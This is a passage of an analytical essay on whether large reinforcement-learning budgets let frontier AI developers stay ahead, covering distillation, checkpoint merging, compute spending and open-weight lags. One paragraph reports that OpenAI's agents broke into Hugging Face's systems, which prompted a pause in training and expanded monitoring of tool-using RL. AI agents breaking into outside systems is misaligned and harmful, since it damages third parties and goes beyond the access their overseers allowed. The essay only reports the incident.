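The student must also be able to follow the teacher's reasoning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to write shorter solutions. A smaller student scored 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the concise one, perhaps because the concise solutions skipped steps it needed. This could make some of the savings from a large RL budget harder to copy. But LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation gave a model its teacher's shorter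 reasoning with no loss of performance, on a single machine with eight GPUs. That was self-distillation, so the student was not smaller than the teacher.

Benchmark scores may also overstate how much a student has learned. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 but 0.34 for models distilled from it. So the students learned to write long reasoning but are worse than R1 at matching its length to the problem. The difference in correlation was barely statistically significant, and human response times are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model.

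### Getting more from a finished run

A developer may also be able to replace the last part of a long RL run with something that takes less compute. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the same run. The anchor has high accuracy, while the donor is slightly less accurate but gives shorter answers.

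Their method, SURGE, works on the changes that RL made to each weight matrix, not on the weights themselves:

1. Subtract the weights from before RL from both checkpoints, which leaves the anchor's change $\Delta_a$ and the donor's change $\Delta_b$.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, to find the main directions of the anchor's change.
3. Keep the anchor's change within those directions and use the donor's change everywhere else.

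If $\mathcal{K}$ is the operation that picks out the part within the anchor's main directions, the combined change is

$$\Delta = \Delta_b + \mathcal{K}(\Delta_a - \Delta_b)$$

The number of directions comes from a fixed rule meant to keep about 95% of the anchor's change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. For the two maths models, combining the checkpoints took less than a minute on one GPU, and the result runs as a single model.

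On AIME 2024, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.2%, compared with 50.8% for the best of 19 checkpoints from its RL run. That gain is only four more correct answers out of 120, since the researchers sampled four answers to each of 30 problems. The averages over nine maths tests are better evidence, and for two models they were 2.1 and 1.8 points above the anchor, with 5% and 13% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter programming model scored 83.7% on HumanEval+, compared with 82.8% for its best checkpoint. Averaging the checkpoints or choosing random directions didn't beat the anchor on AIME.

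A gain of two points would be large near a ceiling. In the S-curve example, it exceeds everything that unlimited RL could add beyond 4 times the midpoint. But Yang and colleagues tested one pair of checkpoints from each of three runs. They chose the 95% target using the maths models, so they tested that setting on new data only with the programming model. They don't claim that every pair would improve or that the gains grow with scale. The method also requires a completed run and its saved checkpoints, so a follower can use it on its own training but not on a rival's private model. Yang and colleagues cite other groups that try to predict a run's later weights from its early checkpoints, which could save more compute if it works on large models.

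### What a follower needs in order to copy

A follower needs a capable base model of its own. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of four sizes:

| Parameters in the student | AIME 2024 after distillation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

R1 scored 79.8%, 7 points more than even the largest of these distilled models. Still, distillation made small models useful where RL often failed. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve with RL, but only to 22.3%.

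Followers can also apply RL after distillation. For AIME, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 3,600 steps of RL raised its score to 50.8%, compared with the 28.9% DeepSeek reported. The two groups tested it under different conditions, but the difference is large. Copying can therefore give a follower a better starting point for its own small RL budget.

The other requirement is access to the stronger model's outputs. Imitation needs only the text of its solutions, preferably with the full reasoning. The on-policy method needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's tokens, which anyone can calculate if the teacher's weights are published. The owner of a private model can withhold these probabilities and hide the reasoning, leaving followers only the final answers. The owner can also delay the model's release, and followers have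 nothing to copy until it is out.

Frontier developers benefit from distillation too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how several of them now use RL to train separate experts, for example in mathematics, programming and tool use, and then distil them into one model. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Training experts separately makes a large RL budget easier to use, because skills learned in one stage of RL tend to fade during the next. A company can run many specialised RL projects at once and combine the results, while a follower can copy only the results it has access to.

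DeepSeek concluded from its own comparison that distillation is the economical way to make a small model good at reasoning, but that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

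## What released models show about large RL budgets

Released models don't clearly show the companies with the most compute pulling away from the rest. Those companies should be pulling away if progress at the frontier still depends on larger-scale RL, as DeepSeek suggested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly come from developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, yet in 2026 they matched the leaders' scores from roughly four to seven months earlier. The leaders kept improving at about their previous pace, so the followers didn't close the gap. It is hard to tell how much RL contributed to either group's progress, because frontier developers don't publish what they spend on it.

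### What developers disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, in the company's largest training run so far. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment together. Calculating the RL budget from the number of GPUs would also require the length of the run and the split of compute between stages.

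In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold on 18 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the run on 28 August. Neither document gives the run's size or cost. The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, so Astra's scores don't show what those runs will achieve.

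During that delay, the immediate limit on OpenAI's largest RL run was the need to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring, not money. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If generating rollouts takes 70% of the time in an RL run, as *RollPacker* found, monitoring would add about 14% to the cost of the run. OpenAI requires this monitoring for RL with tools on its most capable models, so a follower with weaker models may avoid the expense.

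Outside estimates cover compute as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and the rest to serving users. Only part of the research and training compute produces released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development (R&D) compute budget for 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, and some of those experiments were presumably RL too.

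Followers publish more, but seldom a figure for RL alone:

| Follower | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for R1-Zero and R1 | Under $300,000 | Training after the base model |
| MiniMax, one year to September 2025 | About $32 million | All final training runs, including pretraining |
| Cursor, for Composer 1.5 | More than the base model's pretraining compute | Post-training, which includes RL |

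The MiniMax figure follows from Denain and Wu's estimate that 22.6% of the company's $141 million R&D compute spending went to final runs. The claim about Cursor, which makes a programming tool, comes second-hand from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026), and gives a share but no total. So Cursor could use more compute than its base model's pretraining did and still spend far less on RL than OpenAI.

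### The largest claimed RL budget of 2025

Grok 4 is the closest thing to a test of a very large RL budget, since xAI claimed to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI publishes training-compute estimates alongside its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
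| o3 | April 2025 | – | 147.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

Grok 4 roughly tied with o3, a model three months older. GPT-5 scored slightly higher a month later with less than a seventh of Grok 4's estimated compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored in the same range about six and a half months after Grok 4 with an 86th of Grok 4's estimated compute. The margins of error on all four scores overlap, and Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But the 86-fold gap is so wide that Grok 4 would still have used more compute than Kimi K2.5 even if the estimates had large errors.

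The comparison shows that a very large RL budget doesn't guarantee a lead, but xAI may have used its compute badly, so it doesn't show that more RL had stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. Khatri and colleagues found that extra compute can't make up for a training recipe whose performance levels off at a low level. A better test would compare GPT-5 with a version trained with ten times as much RL, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

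### Ord's forecast a year later

In October 2025, Ord predicted that another tenfold increase in RL compute would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which cheap scaling would end. The best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen from GPT-5's 150 to the 166 that its *Data Insights* reports for Astra. That rise took 13 months, a pace of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI had measured about the same pace from April 2024 to the end of 2025, so progress didn't visibly slow.

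Ord's claim was about cost, though. OpenAI's yearly spending on compute roughly tripled over this period. If each year's 15-point gain costs three times as much as the previous year's, returns are diminishing in the sense that each extra dollar adds less. A rise of 16 points could also be the one further jump he predicted.

Pretraining probably changed as well. GPT-5 was an unusual starting point because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same summary predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's reduction in training compute. If Astra has a much larger base model, part of the 16 points is due to pretraining. The rule from the chess experiments implies that a developer that had raised RL compute nearly to the level of pretraining compute would have had good reason to shift compute back toward pretraining.

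The role of inference is just as unclear. Ord attributed most of RL's benefit to longer reasoning. But in OpenAI's tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens. So at least some of the progress didn't require longer answers, although a larger model may need more compute for each token.

RL methods may also have improved. Epoch AI argues that companies had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of their costs, and that better and more varied tasks have probably made the slope steeper since o3. It cites a comparison at much smaller scale in which a newer recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the slope doubled, a developer would need about 100 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference, rather than the 10,000 times more that Ord estimated. Epoch AI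 has no RL curve for a recent frontier model to confirm that the slope has become steeper.

Industry analysts have been more definite. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains were coming from increases in RL compute. In an April review, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But reasoning models differ from earlier ones in both their RL and their use of inference, so the faster progress doesn't measure the return on RL alone.

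### How far followers trail

Epoch AI has the most general measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models. On its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), open-weight models trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

For each day in the later period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples, even if its actual score was somewhat lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

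The average difference in level was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, the leaders take a little over six months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the stricter figure.

On hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier for two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter from the Chinese developer Z.ai (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

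The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its time. On this test, V4-Pro was therefore further behind than the headline range of four to seven months.

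Later measurements are near the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, in one-line findings, a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in hacking (October 2026), where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't establish that the lag is growing.

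Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. Hosting can bias results the other way, since people often run open-weight models through outside companies, some of which may degrade them.

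### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

The lag is the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched. It doesn't show how long the follower will need to match today's best closed model. The models that GLM-5.2 most closely matches on the short hacking tasks came out in February 2026. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

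The gap in scores is roughly the lag multiplied by the leaders' rate of improvement. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5.2 points a month, so a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. On an older test where the leaders had stopped improving, the same lag would mean a gap close to zero. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the level of a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

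Long tasks can widen the gap further, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

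Measurements of released models also miss anything the leaders keep private. If a leader withholds its best model for months, the true lag is longer than the measured lag by about the same amount of time.

The value of the remaining gap depends on the customer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. Interconnects AI counters that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight developers are always catching up. On that view, a six-month lead is valuable if the leader can maintain it.

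### Flattening returns or similar budgets

If followers stay close because the leaders' extra compute no longer improves their models much, the gap in points should shrink, but there is no sign that it is closing. It was about 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 8 in 2026. Epoch AI revises the index as new results arrive, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable and can't establish that the gap grew. Epoch AI described o3 and GPT-5 as about 7 points apart in October, but they are less than 3 apart in the 2026 table. The leaders' scores also haven't levelled off.

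A log-linear law fits this pattern better than a ceiling does, because under such a law a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind.

Another possibility is that RL budgets differ less than people assume, even though total compute budgets differ widely. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was 23 times what Z.ai spent in the year to mid-2025 and 35 times what MiniMax spent in a slightly later year. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined. A follower that starts from a small base model and puts most of its compute into RL, as Cursor reportedly did, may trail by much less in RL compute than in total compute, but nobody outside these companies has the figures to check.

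### How long a hundredfold handicap lasts

As costs fall, a follower can reproduce an old result with less compute. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

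Training gets cheaper too, though no yearly rate for RL alone is available. Suppose the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of $f$ each year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute can then reproduce the leader's current model after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln f}$$

years, which is 4.2 years at threefold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold. By then, the leader will have moved on. If the leader's effective compute (its compute multiplied by its efficiency) grows by a factor of $l$ each year, the time needed to draw level becomes $\ln 100 / (\ln f - \ln l)$:

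| Follower's yearly gain | Leader stands still | Leader gains 2-fold a year | Leader gains as fast as the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | Never |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | Never |

The last column is the most realistic if both sides use the same improvements. The follower never catches up, but its lag stays constant, and rapid growth makes that lag short. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute is then about 22 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 11 months behind. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead, the lags are about 17 and 9 months.

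Falling costs and rising budgets could explain why followers with a tenth of the compute trail by less than a year. They don't quite explain a lag of only four to seven months, let alone how Kimi K2.5 caught up with Grok 4 in under seven months despite an 86-fold disadvantage in compute.

### What copying adds

Copying could account for the rest, because it helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Denain and Wu cite its claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation reduced the gap from tenfold to threefold, the lag calculated above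 would fall to between four and five months, close to Epoch AI's measurement. The inputs are too rough for this agreement to count as confirmation.

Timing limits how much followers can copy after a release. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that instantly understood a new closed model would need perhaps three months to train its own. A four-month lag would leave only a month to collect outputs and work out the method. Followers must therefore be doing much of the work in parallel, using ideas that spread earlier through publications, rumours and job changes.

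The way followers divide their R&D compute is little evidence that copying saves them a lot of it. A company that learns from others what works should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu add that MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its Hailuo video models are excluded.

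Distilled models may also be less capable overall than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own large-scale RL for reasoning across many kinds of task. If that is right, distillation helps followers catch up most on the skills that benchmarks measure best.

### Whether money can buy enough tasks

A developer can use a very large RL budget only if it has enough tasks of suitable difficulty. In February 2026, a manager at Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Much of that work consists of building environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks. To simulate online banking, for example, developers have to reproduce almost every step a user might take.

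*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a task for RL must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because a developer can copy a software project as often as needed. Shopping on a real website is easy to verify, since a program can check whether the order arrived, but it isn't grindable because the shop would detect and block a thousand automated customers. The essay suggests this is one underrated reason why AI has progressed more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming.

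Developers can spend money to overcome this limit where they can build a good imitation. Companies already pay people to clone common applications, and the essay expects models to take over this work once they can program well enough. A frontier developer can afford more of these clones, but it may not keep the advantage to itself, because suppliers such as Scale AI serve several customers. Interconnects AI expects open-weight models to stay closest to the frontier in programming, where public code and automatic tests are plentiful. A large budget is more likely to buy a durable lead in fields where the developer must build expensive private environments.

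Some tasks can't be simulated well enough. Winning a court case or building a company depends on how other people respond, and the result may take months or years. More chips don't help much with that delay, because each RL update depends on the one before. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had waited a week for its results, the run would have taken 200 years. Larger batches could reduce the number of steps, but would require far more real court cases or companies at once.

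Developers are betting that skills learned in simulated tasks will carry over to real ones, which would let them avoid this problem. The manager at Scale AI told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens, but that there are "fundamental limitations". His company sells training environments and would gain if developers believed that each field needs its own. According to the essay on Patel's site, how well skills carry over is an open empirical question, and it is unclear whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would be enough to produce a fully general system.
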